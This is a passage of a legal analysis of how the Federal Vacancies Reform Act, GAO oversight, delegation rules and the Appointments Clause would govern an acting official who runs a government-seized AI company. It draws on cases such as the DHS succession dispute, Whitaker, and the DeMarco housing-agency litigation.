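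GAO checks little more than whether the official used the acting title or performed exclusive duties. Its decision does not mention the Third Circuit's ruling from six months earlier, and it leaves open whether the department followed its own order when it chose Richardson. A challenger could raise both points in court, so an agency that relied on GAO's view might still lose.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) ran into the limits of delegation in 2026, when the White House missed the deadline for nominating a director. In Bloomberg Law's *White House's Missed Deadline on CDC Pick Constrains Acting Role* (2026), O'Connell explained that an official without the acting title can perform only the delegable parts of the job. O'Connell said one of the director's tasks could go only to Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the Secretary of Health and Human Services, who oversees the CDC, and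 not to another senior official.

O'Connell thinks the Third Circuit was wrong about delegation but expects its ruling to encourage lawsuits against the CDC. If the narrow reading is right, the CDC could continue nearly all its work, but Secretary Kennedy would have to make one decision himself. That would give him more control over that decision and put only modest pressure on the President to nominate a director.

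### Five decisions at the seized company

The effect on an AI company would depend on how Congress worded each power. Suppose the takeover law gives the Administrator a general power to delegate, and the acting Administrator delegates everything possible to the chief executive on 25 September 2027. Suppose also that the delegation remains valid after the acting Administrator leaves. The table shows which of five decisions section 3348 would treat as exclusive, given some plausible wording.

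| Decision | Wording of the law or rule | Exclusive on the narrow reading? | Exclusive on the broad reading? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model | The Administrator shall approve each release | No | Yes |
| Military use | Only the Administrator may approve it, and may not delegate the decision | Yes | Yes |
| Dismissing safety staff | The Administrator may hire and remove employees | No | Yes |
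| Signing a computing contract | The Administrator or a contracting officer may sign | No | No |
| Sharing model weights | A June 2027 regulation reserves the decision for the Administrator | No | No |

On the narrow reading, the chief executive could make every decision except the one on military use. On the broad reading, the chief executive could sign the contract but could not release a model or dismiss the safety staff. The September delegation would not authorize either of those two actions, because the takeover law assigns them to one office and the delegation came after the vacancy began.

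The result for model weights is the most worrying. The acting Administrator wrote the rule reserving the decision to transfer them to the Administrator, but the rule came too late to count under section 3348. Someone harmed by a transfer could still argue that the agency had broken its own regulation. Congress could avoid the problem by putting the restriction in the takeover law, as the table assumes it did for military use.

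Section 3347 is a separate obstacle because the September order gives most of the Administrator's powers to one person. The reserved power over military use might help the government. The Ninth Circuit rejected the delegation to Chattah partly because the government insisted that a US attorney has no exclusive duties, which left no difference between Chattah's job and an acting US attorney's. At the company, the reserved power would distinguish the chief executive's job from an acting Administrator's. But Lamberth was not persuaded by the three powers that Morales kept, and a judge might ask whether the chief executive was still running the company in every important respect.

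The answer could also depend on which court heard the case. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco, so a customer who sued there to challenge the release of a model would be in the Ninth Circuit. Appeals in federal contract disputes generally go to the Federal Circuit, as do many federal employees' appeals against dismissal, and *Arthrex* is the law in that court. Unless the Supreme Court settles the disagreement, one court could uphold the chief executive's computing contract while another held the same delegation unlawful.

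### Who could sign the delegation?

All these arrangements need a superior who lawfully holds the powers and can pass them on. Bondi could delegate to Habba and Chattah because the Attorney General's office was filled. FEMA's and the CDC's managers each worked under a department with its own Secretary.

The Administrator of a freestanding agency has no such superior within the agency. If the Vacancies Act does not cover an office that no one has held, no acting Administrator could sign a delegation either, and the chief executive would have no federal authority unless the takeover law granted it.

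If the Act does cover the office, a lawful acting Administrator could sign the order before the deadline, as in the example. It is less certain that the order would remain valid while the top office was empty. *Arthrex* gives some support, since the patent commissioner used delegated powers while both higher posts were vacant. But the patent office belongs to the Commerce Department, whose Secretary could have stepped in. At a freestanding agency with no head, nobody could revise the delegation, withdraw it from a chief executive who abused it, or make the decision on military use. The President could fire the chief executive, but a replacement would need a new delegation unless the original order named the position instead of the person.

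Congress could avoid most of these problems by placing the Administrator inside the Commerce Department. If that office were vacant, the Secretary could perform its exclusive duties and delegate the others, although the three appeals courts would still object to delegating them all to one person. If Congress gave the powers directly to the Secretary and created no Administrator, there would be no vacancy under section 3347 while the Secretary was in office, so the Secretary could put the chief executive in charge indefinitely.

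## Finding a violation and what follows from it

Suppose the President nominates no one, and the acting Administrator keeps running the seized company after 26 September 2027, the last day the Vacancies Act allows. The Act gives no official the job of removing someone who overstays, so the acting Administrator could go on signing orders until Congress applied enough pressure or somebody won a lawsuit.

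### What agencies must report and what GAO can do

Section 3349 of Title 5 of the U.S. Code requires the head of each agency to notify GAO and both houses of Congress as soon as an office falls vacant. The agency head must also report who is acting, who the nominee is, and when a nomination fails. The section sets no penalty for a late or missing report. At a freestanding AI agency, the duty would fall on the acting Administrator, who would have little reason to draw attention to an expired deadline. If the agency's lawyers decided that the Act did not cover an office nobody had held, the agency might report nothing.

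When GAO determines that an acting official has passed the time limit, it must immediately tell the President, the government's personnel office and several congressional committees. The Congressional Research Service points out that the Act does not oblige GAO to make this determination. GAO cannot remove the official or cancel anything the official has done. It gives legal opinions on other questions about acting service when Congress asks, but these can take more than a year. House Democrats asked about FEMA's leadership on 20 May 2025, and GAO answered on 28 May 2026.

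GAO reported three violations in autumn 2026. In the most serious, Matthew Soldner had been serving unlawfully as acting director of the Education Department's research institute since 19 November 2025, and was still serving when GAO issued its letter on 1 October (B-338094, *Violation of the Time Limit Imposed by the Federal Vacancies Reform Act*).

The other two letters have the same title and are dated 17 September. In B-338093, GAO found that Mark Priebe had overstayed as the Education Department's acting inspector general from 7 December 2025 to 7 April 2026. Priebe returned to the role on 12 May, which was lawful because a nomination was pending. In B-338097, GAO objected to a single memo of 1 December 2025 in which Duane Townsend used the title of acting inspector general at the Commerce Department.

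GAO can evidently detect a single misused title, but it issued its letter on Priebe five months after the violation had ended. Satya Thallam, a former White House official, argues in *Void Where Not Prohibited* (Yale Journal on Regulation, 2026) that GAO's findings are sporadic because they depend largely on what agencies report. This dependence would matter less at a seized AI company, because journalists and rival developers would themselves track how long an acting official had served.

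GAO's leadership was in dispute by November. Heckman (2026), in *Lame-duck Congress expedites search for next GAO leader*, reports that members of Congress had 24 hours to find candidates to head the office, in a process that top Democrats called a "sham". The previous search took a congressional commission more than a year. A head chosen in a hurry might be slower to criticize the President's preferred official, although finding that 210 days have passed requires little judgment.

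### Nancy Berryhill gives up a title

Pressure from GAO and Congress can work quickly. On 6 March 2018, GAO's *Violation of the Time Limit Imposed by the Federal Vacancies Reform Act* reported that Nancy Berryhill's service as acting Commissioner of Social Security had been unlawful since 17 November 2017, when the 300 days allowed after an inauguration ran out. A House subcommittee held a hearing on the vacancy the next day, and Berryhill dropped the title.

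Berryhill kept running the agency. According to *Social Security is now headless because of Trump’s inaction* (Davidson, 2018), she told employees that she would continue to lead it from her permanent job as a deputy commissioner, and that the public would notice no difference. A spokesman said that GAO's finding would not void anything the agency had done since November. Davidson was less sure, because in those months the agency had ended its contract with a union and announced the closing of an office in Milwaukee, and it was unclear what part Berryhill had played in either decision.

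Berryhill could keep leading the agency because she already had a senior job there. An under secretary of commerce who was running the AI company part-time would have no such job at the company, so giving up the acting title would probably mean leaving. The company's chief executive might then take over under a delegation, which GAO would probably accept.

### Void and voidable acts

The Act's main penalty applies to decisions. Under section 3348(d), if someone serving unlawfully performs an exclusive duty of a vacant office, the action "shall have no force or effect" and "may not be ratified". Lawyers call such an action void, meaning that it never had legal effect. A properly appointed successor cannot make it valid by approving it.

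The Congressional Research Service describes a court that applied the ban on later approval to a statement adopting the earlier action in identical form, with no new reasoning. The same court accepted that an agency may sometimes reconsider the question and reach a similar result. So if an acting Administrator who was serving unlawfully allowed the military to use the company's models, a confirmed successor could not endorse that permission but could reconsider the request and grant a new one.

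Unlawful actions outside section 3348(d) are usually only voidable. A voidable action stands unless a court sets it aside, and the court may decline to do so if the defect did no harm. A lawful official can also approve it afterwards.

The consequences of a violation therefore depend largely on whether exclusive duties are read narrowly or broadly, which is disputed. On the narrow reading, an unlawful model release would usually be voidable, so it would probably stand if a confirmed Administrator approved it a year later. On the broad reading, the release would be void.

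Section 3348(e) also exempts some offices from the penalty:

- the general counsels of the National Labor Relations Board and the Federal Labor Relations Authority
- Senate-confirmed inspectors general and chief financial officers
- any office whose work a statute expressly forbids the agency head to do

Congress apparently wanted to protect the independence of these officials. Section 3348 normally lets the agency head take over a vacant office's exclusive duties, which would be a problem if the office's job were to investigate the agency. But the exemption also removes the penalty, so section 3348(d) does not void anything Priebe did during the four months he overstayed in an exempt office. In *SW General*, the Supreme Court left open what remedy applies to the exempt offices.

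The drafters of a takeover law could trigger the last exemption by accident. Suppose Congress created a Senate-confirmed safety officer and, to protect that officer from interference, barred the Administrator from doing the officer's job. If the post fell vacant and someone unlawfully acted in it, the bar would mean that person's approval of a dangerous model was no longer automatically void.

### Who could sue over the seized company

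A person who sues in federal court generally needs a concrete injury that the challenged action caused and that a ruling could remedy. The Vacancies Act does not create a right to sue, so a challenger usually must rely on another law, such as the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts review agency decisions.

Thallam describes three options for a company that receives an order from an official who has stayed past the Act's time limit. It can obey and lose the money it spends on complying. It can sue early and pay lawyers to prove that the official's time has run out, which the dates already show. Or it can ignore the order and raise the violation as a defense if the agency tries to enforce it, at the risk that the court disagrees. The ambulance company in *SW General* used the violation as a defense and won, but the Supreme Court ruled more than four years after the complaint against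 the company.

Dismissed employees of the seized company would have some of the strongest claims, because they would have lost their pay and a court could order the company to take them back. However, they might have to go to an administrative board first under federal employment law. Customers would also have a good claim if the interim head cut off their access to the models or changed their contracts.

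The former owners might find it hard to challenge the interim head, because their main loss would come from the takeover law itself. If that law took all their shares at a fixed price, nothing the interim head did later would make them poorer. They would have a better case if they kept a minority stake, or if the interim head decided how much to pay them.

Competitors could sue if the agency regulated them, and perhaps if it damaged their business, for example by selling access to the seized models below cost. They would have to show that they were losing customers or money, because objecting to a government-owned rival is not a legal injury.

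The most dangerous decisions might leave nobody able to sue. If the interim head secretly gave the model weights to another agency or a foreign government, employees and customers might not lose anything a court could measure. Courts also generally reject grievances that the whole public shares, such as the fear that releasing a model would cause a catastrophe. People harmed by a classified military operation might never learn that the model was used in it.

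### The Homeland Security dispute

The best-documented case of unlawful acting service began with a drafting mistake at the Department of Homeland Security. Under the Homeland Security Act, the deputy secretary is first in line to act as Secretary and the under secretary for management is second. The Secretary may set the order of succession after them. The Act puts no time limit on acting service under this rule.

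In April 2019 the department was using two lists. One, in an executive order by President Obama, applied if the Secretary died, resigned or could not do the job. The other, called Annex A, applied if the Secretary was unavailable during a disaster or other emergency.

Secretary Kirstjen Nielsen submitted her resignation on 7 April, and President Trump announced on Twitter that Kevin McAleenan, the head of Customs and Border Protection, would take over. According to *AsylumWorks v. Mayorkas* (Howell 2022), McAleenan was then seventh in line. Two days later Nielsen signed a memo that moved his post up to third, but it changed only Annex A, which didn't cover resignations, so Obama's list still applied. Every post above Christopher Krebs's on that list was empty, so Krebs, the Senate-confirmed director of the department's cybersecurity agency, should have become acting Secretary. McAleenan took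 over instead on 10 April.

On 8 November McAleenan signed an order that extended Annex A to resignations and moved the under secretary for strategy, policy and plans from 11th place to fourth. He resigned five days later. Chad Wolf, whom the Senate had just confirmed to that under secretary post, became acting Secretary. Wolf then changed the list for deputy secretary so that Ken Cuccinelli, a senior official at the department's immigration services agency, could perform the duties of that job.

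Two House committee chairs immediately asked GAO for an "emergency review", according to the House Oversight Committee Democrats' *Thompson and Maloney Release GAO Decision* (2020). Nine months later, GAO's *Department of Homeland Security—Legality of Service of Acting Secretary of Homeland Security* (2020) concluded that McAleenan had never been the lawful acting Secretary and so could not change the order of succession. Wolf and Cuccinelli held their positions because of his changes, so their appointments were invalid too. GAO left the question of what to do about their decisions to the department's inspector general.

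The department argued that Nielsen had plainly meant McAleenan to succeed her. A covering memo from its top lawyer described the change as her desired order of succession, and her farewell message also supported the department's account. GAO accepted that she might have intended this but held that the clear text of the order controlled. The department was probably right about what Nielsen wanted, but GAO had the better legal argument, because a succession order should settle who is in charge without an inquiry into what the previous Secretary intended.

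In its reply of 17 August, DHS (2020) added that section 3349 lets GAO report only violations of the 210-day limit. That is a fair reading, but GAO was answering a request from Congress, and its decision did not bind the department. Four days later, GAO refused to withdraw the decision and rejected an accusation of political bias.

#### What the courts set aside

Cuccinelli had already lost a separate case in March 2020 over his earlier appointment as acting head of the immigration services agency. The law firm Miller Mayer notes that the government dropped its appeal on 14 August, the day of GAO's decision.

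On 11 September 2020, the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland issued the first ruling against Wolf that led to an injunction, in *Casa de Maryland v. Wolf*. Five nonprofits had challenged new rules that made it harder for asylum seekers to get work permits. The judge blocked parts of the rules, but only for members of two of the groups.

The department meanwhile tried to repair Wolf's position. If McAleenan's changes were invalid, Obama's list might have made Peter Gaynor, the head of FEMA, the acting Secretary. On 10 September Gaynor used whatever authority he might have to reissue the same order of succession, which put Wolf back in charge. Wolf then approved his own earlier decisions.

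This did not persuade Judge Garaufis (2020) in *Batalla Vidal v. Wolf*, a case about DACA, which protects from deportation people brought to the United States illegally as children. In July 2020 Wolf had closed the program to new applicants and cut renewals from two years to one. On 14 November Garaufis held that Wolf had no authority to do this, citing GAO's finding in support, as Axios' *Federal judge invalidates DACA suspension* (2020) reported. He later set Wolf's memo aside, which restored the program's earlier terms.

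By January 2021, six judicial opinions had found the department's choice of acting Secretary unlawful. Two of the asylum rules still applied to most applicants until 7 February 2022, when Howell set them aside for everyone. A Senate-confirmed Secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, had approved one of them in May 2021, but Howell held that his approval could not cure the defect.

Judges disagree on that last point. One trial court thought that the Vacancies Act's ban did not apply because Wolf had claimed to serve under the Homeland Security Act, so a lawful Secretary could approve his decisions. Two later decisions applied the ban because the Vacancies Act still covered the vacant office. The same question would arise at the seized company if the takeover law had its own succession rule and the wrong person took charge under it.

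Howell's order restored a 30-day deadline for deciding work permit applications, which one of the rules had abolished. In July 2022 the winning side filed AsylumWorks' *Plaintiffs' Motion to Enforce* (2022) to ask the judge to make the government meet the deadline.

### William Perry Pendley and the renewed orders

The Interior Department used 32 temporary orders over three years to delegate the duties of the director of its Bureau of Land Management, which manages federal land, rather than name an acting director. William Perry Pendley was running the bureau under this arrangement when Montana's governor, Steve Bullock, sued.

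A federal court in Montana ruled on 25 September 2020 that Pendley's service was unlawful. The judge called the arrangement "a matryoshka doll of delegated authorities" and did not believe that Pendley was just a subordinate with extra duties, partly because the government had repeatedly presented him as the acting director. The court still had to work out which of the bureau's decisions were invalid. A seized company's managers could face the same problem on a larger scale, with thousands of contracts, dismissals and model updates to sort through.

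### What a court cannot undo

A court can reinstate a dismissed researcher with back pay or cancel a rule or contract, but even these remedies are incomplete. Asylum seekers who waited longer for work permits in 2021 did not get those months back, and a safety team that the interim head dismissed might have taken other jobs before a judge ruled. If the company had released a model only through its own servers, a court could order it to cut off access, but nobody could undo what users had already done with the model.

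Model weights are different because anyone who has a copy can make more. If the weights fill two terabytes, copying them over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 27 minutes. A judge could later declare the transfer void and order the recipient to delete the files, but could not be sure that no other copies existed, and would have little power over a foreign government. If the interim head had published the weights on the internet, an order to delete them would be nearly useless. A court also cannot reverse a military attack that the model helped to plan.

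Findings of unlawful service have taken much longer. Two further GAO letters, both titled *Violation of the Time Limit Imposed by the Federal Vacancies Reform Act*, concerned Richard Visek, the State Department's acting legal adviser (2024), and Tae Johnson, the acting head of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (2023).

| Official or policy | Unlawful service began, or policy started | Finding | Days |
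|---|---|---|---:|
| Asylum work permit rules, for members of two groups | 21 August 2020 | Court, 11 September 2020 | 21 |
| Nancy Berryhill | 18 November 2017 | GAO, 6 March 2018 | 108 |
| Chad Wolf's DACA memo | 28 July 2020 | Court, 14 November 2020 | 109 |
| Richard Visek | 2 August 2023 | GAO, 25 January 2024 | 176 |
| Matthew Soldner | 19 November 2025 | GAO, 1 October 2026 | 316 |
| Tae Johnson | 16 November 2021 | GAO, 8 February 2023 | 449 |
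| Kevin McAleenan | 10 April 2019 | GAO, 14 August 2020 | 492 |
| Asylum work permit rules, for everyone else | 21 August 2020 | Court, 7 February 2022 | 535 |

If the acting Administrator began overstaying on 27 September 2027 and GAO took as long as it did in the Berryhill case, its letter would arrive on 13 January 2028. If it took as long as in the Soldner case, the letter would arrive on 8 August 2028. A lawsuit might take even longer. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled against Kari Lake about a year after she began running the government's broadcasting agency.

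The 21-day case is the most encouraging, but it was fast partly because the department had published the rules two months before they took effect, which gave the nonprofits time to prepare. A judge can act even faster in an emergency, sometimes within a day, if someone asks. But an order to copy the weights or support a military operation would probably be secret, so a court could stop it only if an employee with access to the plan warned someone who had the right to sue.

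## Testing acting service against the Constitution

An acting Administrator could meet every requirement of the Vacancies Act and still hold power unconstitutionally. The head of a freestanding AI agency would be a principal officer, who needs Senate confirmation, but an acting head would use the office's powers without it. The Supreme Court has directly approved an arrangement like this only once, in an 1898 case about a missionary's pay in Bangkok.

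### A missionary in charge of a consulate

In June 1892 Sempronius Boyd, the American minister and consul general in Siam, was so ill that he expected to die. The vice-consul who should have stood in for him was still in the United States and had not taken up the post, so Boyd asked Lewis Eaton, a missionary with no government job, to run the consulate. He swore Eaton in and left for Missouri on 12 July. Eaton was in sole charge for ten months, until the vice-consul took over on 18 May 1893. The State Department knew about the arrangement and treated Eaton's letters as official.

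Boyd and Eaton later claimed pay for some of the same months. The government argued that neither the law nor the Constitution allowed Eaton's appointment, since the Appointments Clause lists consuls among the officers who need Senate consent. The Supreme Court ruled for Eaton in *United States v. Eaton* (1898). It held that Congress could let the President provide for vice-consuls without Senate consent, because a subordinate who does a superior's job "for a limited time and under special and temporary conditions" does not become the superior. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, no subordinate could ever fill in for a superior, even in an emergency. The Court also relied on more than forty years of practice.

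The Court did not specify how long a "limited time" is or which conditions are "special". It evidently accepted ten months when the consul was sick and on the other side of the world. According to the Congressional Research Service, some scholars argue that *Eaton* covers only temporary absences like Boyd's, not offices whose holders have left permanently. That reading is probably too narrow, because the Court described the consular regulations as also covering the gap after a consul's death and expressed no doubt about that use.

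*Eaton* is a weaker precedent for an acting agency head. A consul took instructions from the Secretary of State, so a Senate-confirmed official was supervising the missionary. Nobody below the President would supervise an acting Administrator.

### Matthew Whitaker at the Justice Department

The question became urgent in November 2018, when Attorney General Jeff Sessions resigned. President Trump passed over the Senate-confirmed deputy and chose Sessions's chief of staff, Matthew Whitaker, who held no Senate-confirmed post, as acting Attorney General. The White House's *Memorandum for Matthew George Whitaker* (2018) told him to serve until the President appointed or designated someone else. Whitaker qualified under the Vacancies Act as a senior employee of the department.

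The Congressional Research Service's *Who Can Serve as Acting Attorney General* describes two main arguments against him. The first was that the Attorney General's own succession law, which puts the deputy first, displaced the Vacancies Act. Leandra English made a similar argument about the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and both arguments have the same weakness. The second, a constitutional argument, was that anyone who exercised the Attorney General's full powers was a principal officer, because the Attorney General has no superior except the President.

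Maryland challenged Whitaker's authority on 13 November in a lawsuit over the Affordable Care Act. In *Motion of Thomas C. Goldstein for Appointment as Amicus Curiae*, the lawyer Goldstein (2018) asked the secret court that oversees foreign intelligence surveillance to let him brief it on whether Whitaker's appointment was lawful.

#### The historical defense

The Office of Legal Counsel (2018) accepted that the Attorney General is a principal officer but denied that an acting Attorney General is one. It relied mostly on history. In 1792 Congress let President Washington fill vacancies at the head of the State, Treasury and War departments with "any person or persons", including people with no federal job. The Office counted more than 160 occasions between 1809 and 1860 when someone without a Senate-confirmed post, usually a chief clerk, temporarily ran a cabinet department. In 1829 President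 Jackson put Alexander Hamilton's son James, who apparently had no government position, in charge of the State Department for three weeks.

The Office also warned that the critics' rule could leave departments without anyone able to run them, because most confirmed officials leave at the end of an administration and the Senate could refuse to confirm their successors. The rule would also make the Vacancies Act and about a dozen other laws partly unconstitutional.

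This history is strong evidence that an unconfirmed person can run a department at least briefly, but much weaker evidence for service that lasts years. John Boyle, the Navy's chief clerk, acted as Secretary 13 times in the 1830s for a total of 466 days, an average of about five weeks each time. Another chief clerk, Asbury Dickins, ran the Treasury or State Department 18 times for an average of 20 days. Many of these clerks covered for a Secretary who was ill or out of town.

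The Office's practical argument was also weak in Whitaker's case, because the Justice Department had a confirmed deputy, a confirmed Solicitor General and several confirmed assistant attorneys general. The Office partly acknowledged this weakness but replied that the Constitution allows unconfirmed acting heads even when a confirmed official is available. A new AI agency would have a better claim of necessity, because it would have no confirmed officials of its own. But the President could still choose from hundreds of confirmed officials in other agencies.

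#### Justice Thomas's objection

The critics' best judicial support was Justice Thomas's concurrence in *NLRB v. SW General, Inc.*, which the Supreme Court had decided the previous year. The Vacancies Act lets the President "direct" someone to perform an office's duties. Thomas thought this amounted to appointing an officer, because dictionaries from around the time of the framing defined "appoint" to include assigning or designating. He did not object to Presidents appointing inferior officers this way, but he thought that doing so for principal officers raised "grave constitutional concerns".

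Thomas thought Lafe Solomon, the labor board's acting general counsel, was probably a principal officer because the board could neither remove him nor review his decisions to prosecute. He gave no weight to the Senate's agreement to the Vacancies Act. In his view, the Appointments Clause protects the public's liberty, so the Senate cannot waive it.

No other justice joined this opinion, and it leaves some room for acting service. Thomas distinguished *Eaton* in a footnote by pointing out that Solomon had served for more than three years in a post with a four-year term. The Office of Legal Counsel relied on this distinction, since Whitaker had been in the job for a week and his time would run out unless the President nominated someone.

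#### How the courts ruled

Whitaker left in February 2019, when the Senate confirmed William Barr. That month a federal trial judge in Washington rejected a constitutional challenge to Whitaker's authority in a case about his ban on bump stocks, which let a semiautomatic rifle fire almost like a machine gun. Barr then approved the ban, and in 2022 the Third Circuit relied on that approval without deciding whether Whitaker's service had been constitutional.

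According to the Congressional Research Service, courts have so far rejected every constitutional challenge to acting service under the Vacancies Act. One trial court stressed that Congress had authorized acting officials in an unbroken series of laws since 1792. But Matthew Whitaker served as acting Attorney General for only about 14 weeks, so his case could not test whether the Constitution limits how long an acting official may serve.

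### Edward DeMarco and the mortgage companies

The Federal Housing Finance Agency, which has a single Senate-confirmed director, is a better test of that question. In September 2008 the agency took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two shareholder-owned companies that together held or guaranteed nearly half of American mortgages. As conservator, it acquired all the powers of their shareholders, directors and officers. A law passed that summer barred courts from interfering with its work in that role.

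The director resigned in August 2009, and President Obama chose Edward DeMarco, one of the agency's three deputies, as acting director. Obama used the agency's own succession law, under which a deputy serves until the director returns or a successor takes office, with no time limit. He sent the Senate a nomination in November 2010, but the Senate returned it the next month, and he did not nominate anyone else until May 2013. DeMarco served for four years and four months, until January 2014.

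#### The 2012 agreement

DeMarco made his most important decision on 17 August 2012. The Treasury had promised to keep the two companies solvent, and by that June they had drawn $187.5 billion. In return they owed a yearly dividend of 10% on that amount, which they had sometimes borrowed from the Treasury to pay. DeMarco signed an amendment that replaced the fixed dividend with a quarterly payment of their entire net worth above a $3 billion reserve, and the reserve would shrink to zero by 2018.

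The government said this ended the circular borrowing, while the shareholders said it took their companies' profits just as the housing market was recovering. Fannie and Freddie paid the Treasury $130 billion in 2013 and $40 billion in 2014. In 2015, a weaker year, they paid about $16 billion, less than the $19 billion they would have owed under the old terms.

Shareholders sued in 2017. They accepted that DeMarco's service had begun lawfully but argued that it had become unconstitutional by the time he signed. They said that three years was no longer "a limited time" under *Eaton* and that filling a routine vacancy was not a "special" condition. They also pointed to the Recess Appointments Clause, which lets the President fill offices alone while the Senate is away, but for almost two years at most. They argued that acting officials should not serve longer than that.

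In *Rop v. Federal Housing Finance Agency* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan dismissed this claim as a political question, meaning one that judges have no legal standard for answering. The shareholders appealed.

#### The Sixth Circuit's answer

In the Sixth Circuit's *Rop v. Federal Housing Finance Agency* (2022), all three judges agreed that a court could decide the question, and two ruled for the government. Judge Julia Gibbons wrote that an official who temporarily fills a principal office is an inferior officer under *Eaton*, and that Congress may let the President choose inferior officers alone. Congress had done so in the agency's succession law, and Obama had followed it. DeMarco's service was temporary because it would end when the Senate confirmed someone.

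Gibbons saw no constitutional basis for a time limit on acting service. Congress has sometimes set one, as in the Vacancies Act, but many agencies' succession laws have none, and Presidents have relied on those laws for decades. She called it arbitrary to borrow the limit on recess appointments. That limit depends on when the Senate returns and can vote, whereas a vacancy can arise at any time. If a President fired a confirmed director and kept an acting one indefinitely, Congress could pass a limit.

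Judge Amul Thapar dissented, arguing that Congress and the President cannot waive the Senate's role by statute, any more than they can waive the Bill of Rights. He wrote that, under the majority's reasoning, DeMarco's tenure was temporary only in the way that any cabinet secretary's is.

This is the weakest part of the majority opinion. If service counts as temporary whenever a successor could end it, then ten or twenty years would also be temporary, and the words "limited time" in *Eaton* would have no effect. The argument that Congress can step in is not very reassuring either, because a President who liked the acting director could veto a new limit, and Congress would then need two-thirds of each house to get back a power that the Constitution gave the Senate.

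### Three possible time limits

Thapar had more trouble saying where the limit should be. He offered three tests, all of which DeMarco failed.

The first would allow six months in ordinary cases. Congress set that limit in 1795, and Thapar noted that it did not expressly authorize anything longer until 1998. The majority replied that Congress had set no limit in 1792 and had changed the limit several times after 1795, which to them showed that the choice belonged to Congress. Thapar answered that Washington's original secretaries were all still in office in 1792, so Congress had not yet had to think about long vacancies. Even so, a six-month rule would be drastic, because the Vacancies Act's basic period is 210 days and a court that adopted the rule would have to doubt the Act's constitutionality as applied to agency heads.

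Thapar's second test would end acting service when the Senate sitting at the start of the vacancy expires. The Constitution requires the consent of "the Senate", which he thought might mean that particular Senate. Acting service could then last up to two years, or as little as a day. But the Senate usually regards itself as a continuing body, because only a third of its seats come up for election at a time. Nothing in the Clause suggests, either, that the time a President has should depend on when in the electoral cycle a vacancy occurs.

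The third test is a "reasonable time". It comes from a 1977 opinion in which the Office of Legal Counsel considered an acting budget director who had served for three months. The Office listed six factors:

- the nature of the acting official's duties
- the cause of the vacancy
- when it arose
- whether the President had made a nomination
- how much attention the President could give the matter
- anything special affecting the choice, such as a wish to see how the acting official performs

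Thapar disliked this test because judges could too easily use it to avoid ruling against the government. The majority thought the judgment belonged to the President and Congress. But the test's flexibility has an advantage, since a court could reject only extreme cases without choosing a number that is not in the Constitution.

The table shows how each approach applies to DeMarco and to an acting Administrator who takes over on 1 March 2027, assuming that the Vacancies Act covers the office.

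| Approach | DeMarco's last lawful day | Acting Administrator's last lawful day |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | February 2010 | 31 August 2027 |
| End of the sitting Senate | January 2011 | January 2029 |
| Reasonable time | Before August 2012, in Thapar's view | Depends mainly on whether the President has nominated someone |
| Whatever Congress allows | January 2014, when his successor took office | The last day the Vacancies Act permits |

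Only the last approach has the support of an appeals court majority. The Congressional Research Service notes that several courts have refused to infer a time limit from the Appointments Clause when the statute sets none.

### What other courts said about DeMarco

The Eighth Circuit's *Bhatti v. Federal Housing Finance Agency* (2021) rejected the same claim without deciding how long an acting official may serve. It relied on the de facto officer doctrine, which upholds an official's acts under an apparently valid title even if a court later finds the title defective. The court said the doctrine might not protect someone whose appointment was defective from the start, but the shareholders had conceded that DeMarco's was valid at the start. Later directors, whose appointments nobody challenged, had also approved the 2012 agreement.

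Thapar thought the doctrine no longer applied. The Supreme Court held in 1995, and again in 2018, that people who bring a timely Appointments Clause challenge are entitled to relief if they win, partly to encourage such challenges. He seems right. Under the Eighth Circuit's approach, an acting head who started lawfully could stay past any constitutional limit, and nobody harmed by the later decisions would gain anything by suing.

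Approval by a confirmed successor is a more serious obstacle. The Vacancies Act bans later approval only for some violations of the Act itself. If the only defect in a decision were that the acting Administrator who made it had served longer than the Constitution allows, a confirmed Administrator could probably cure the defect by approving the decision.

The 2012 agreement also reached the Supreme Court, in *Collins v. Yellen*, on a different issue. The agency's law let the President remove the director only for cause. The Supreme Court (2021) held that this protection was unconstitutional and that it had never covered an acting director. Obama could have fired DeMarco at any time, so the shareholders could not use the protection to undo what he had signed.

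The Court added that there was no basis for concluding that any head of the agency had lacked authority to do the job. Gibbons found this language helpful, and it does help the government. But the justices were considering the President's power to fire the agency's head, and no one had argued to them that DeMarco had stayed too long. Thomas joined the opinion in full and agreed that the directors were properly appointed. That is a little surprising in light of his concurrence in *SW General*, since DeMarco served for most of a five-year term, just as Solomon had served for most of a four-year one.

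### How much of this applies to an AI company

The housing agency is the closest real example of an acting official running private companies for the government. In *Collins*, the Court held that the agency exercised government power as a conservator, rejecting the argument of a lawyer defending the agency's structure that a conservator merely takes the company's place. The Court reasoned that a special statute gave the agency its authority, let it put the public's interests ahead of the companies', and allowed it to issue subpoenas. An Administrator with similar powers over an AI developer would clearly be exercising executive power, even when making what looked like ordinary business decisions.

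*Collins* also means that the President could fire an acting Administrator at will. If the acting head refused to let an intelligence agency use the company's models, the President could dismiss that person and designate someone else the same afternoon. A takeover law probably could not protect even a confirmed Administrator from being fired at will, and the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) has since struck down similar job protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission. The Senate's vote therefore matters more, because it would be one of the few outside checks on who controlled the company.

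#### The law behind the appointment

The comparison helps the government less on the question of who authorized the acting head. Gibbons's argument depended on a statute that expressly let the President choose an acting director. If the Vacancies Act does not cover an office that nobody has held, and the takeover law does not provide for an acting head, the President would have no such statute and *Rop* would not support the acting Administrator.

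If the Act covers the office, an acting Administrator who kept within its limits would have a somewhat stronger case than DeMarco, because Congress would have both authorized and limited the service. In the earlier example with two failed nominations, acting service lasted 1,030 days, slightly less than the three years DeMarco had served when he signed the 2012 agreement. But if a new President could make two more nominations, acting officials might run the company for almost five years, longer than DeMarco's whole tenure. That would be a good case for a court willing to find a limit in the Constitution. The President could reply that the Senate had considered four nominees in that time, although Thapar would say that a series of failed nominees cannot keep extending the time allowed.

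#### The person in charge

The constitutional risk also depends on who the acting official is. An under secretary of commerce has at least been confirmed by the Senate for another job. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that because the Vacancies Act makes any confirmed official available for acting service, that service has been part of every confirmed job since 1998. The Supreme Court has let Congress give confirmed officers new duties that are "germane" to their existing ones. Running an AI developer is arguably germane to a senior technology policy job at the Commerce Department, but it would be hard to argue that it is germane to an ambassador's job.

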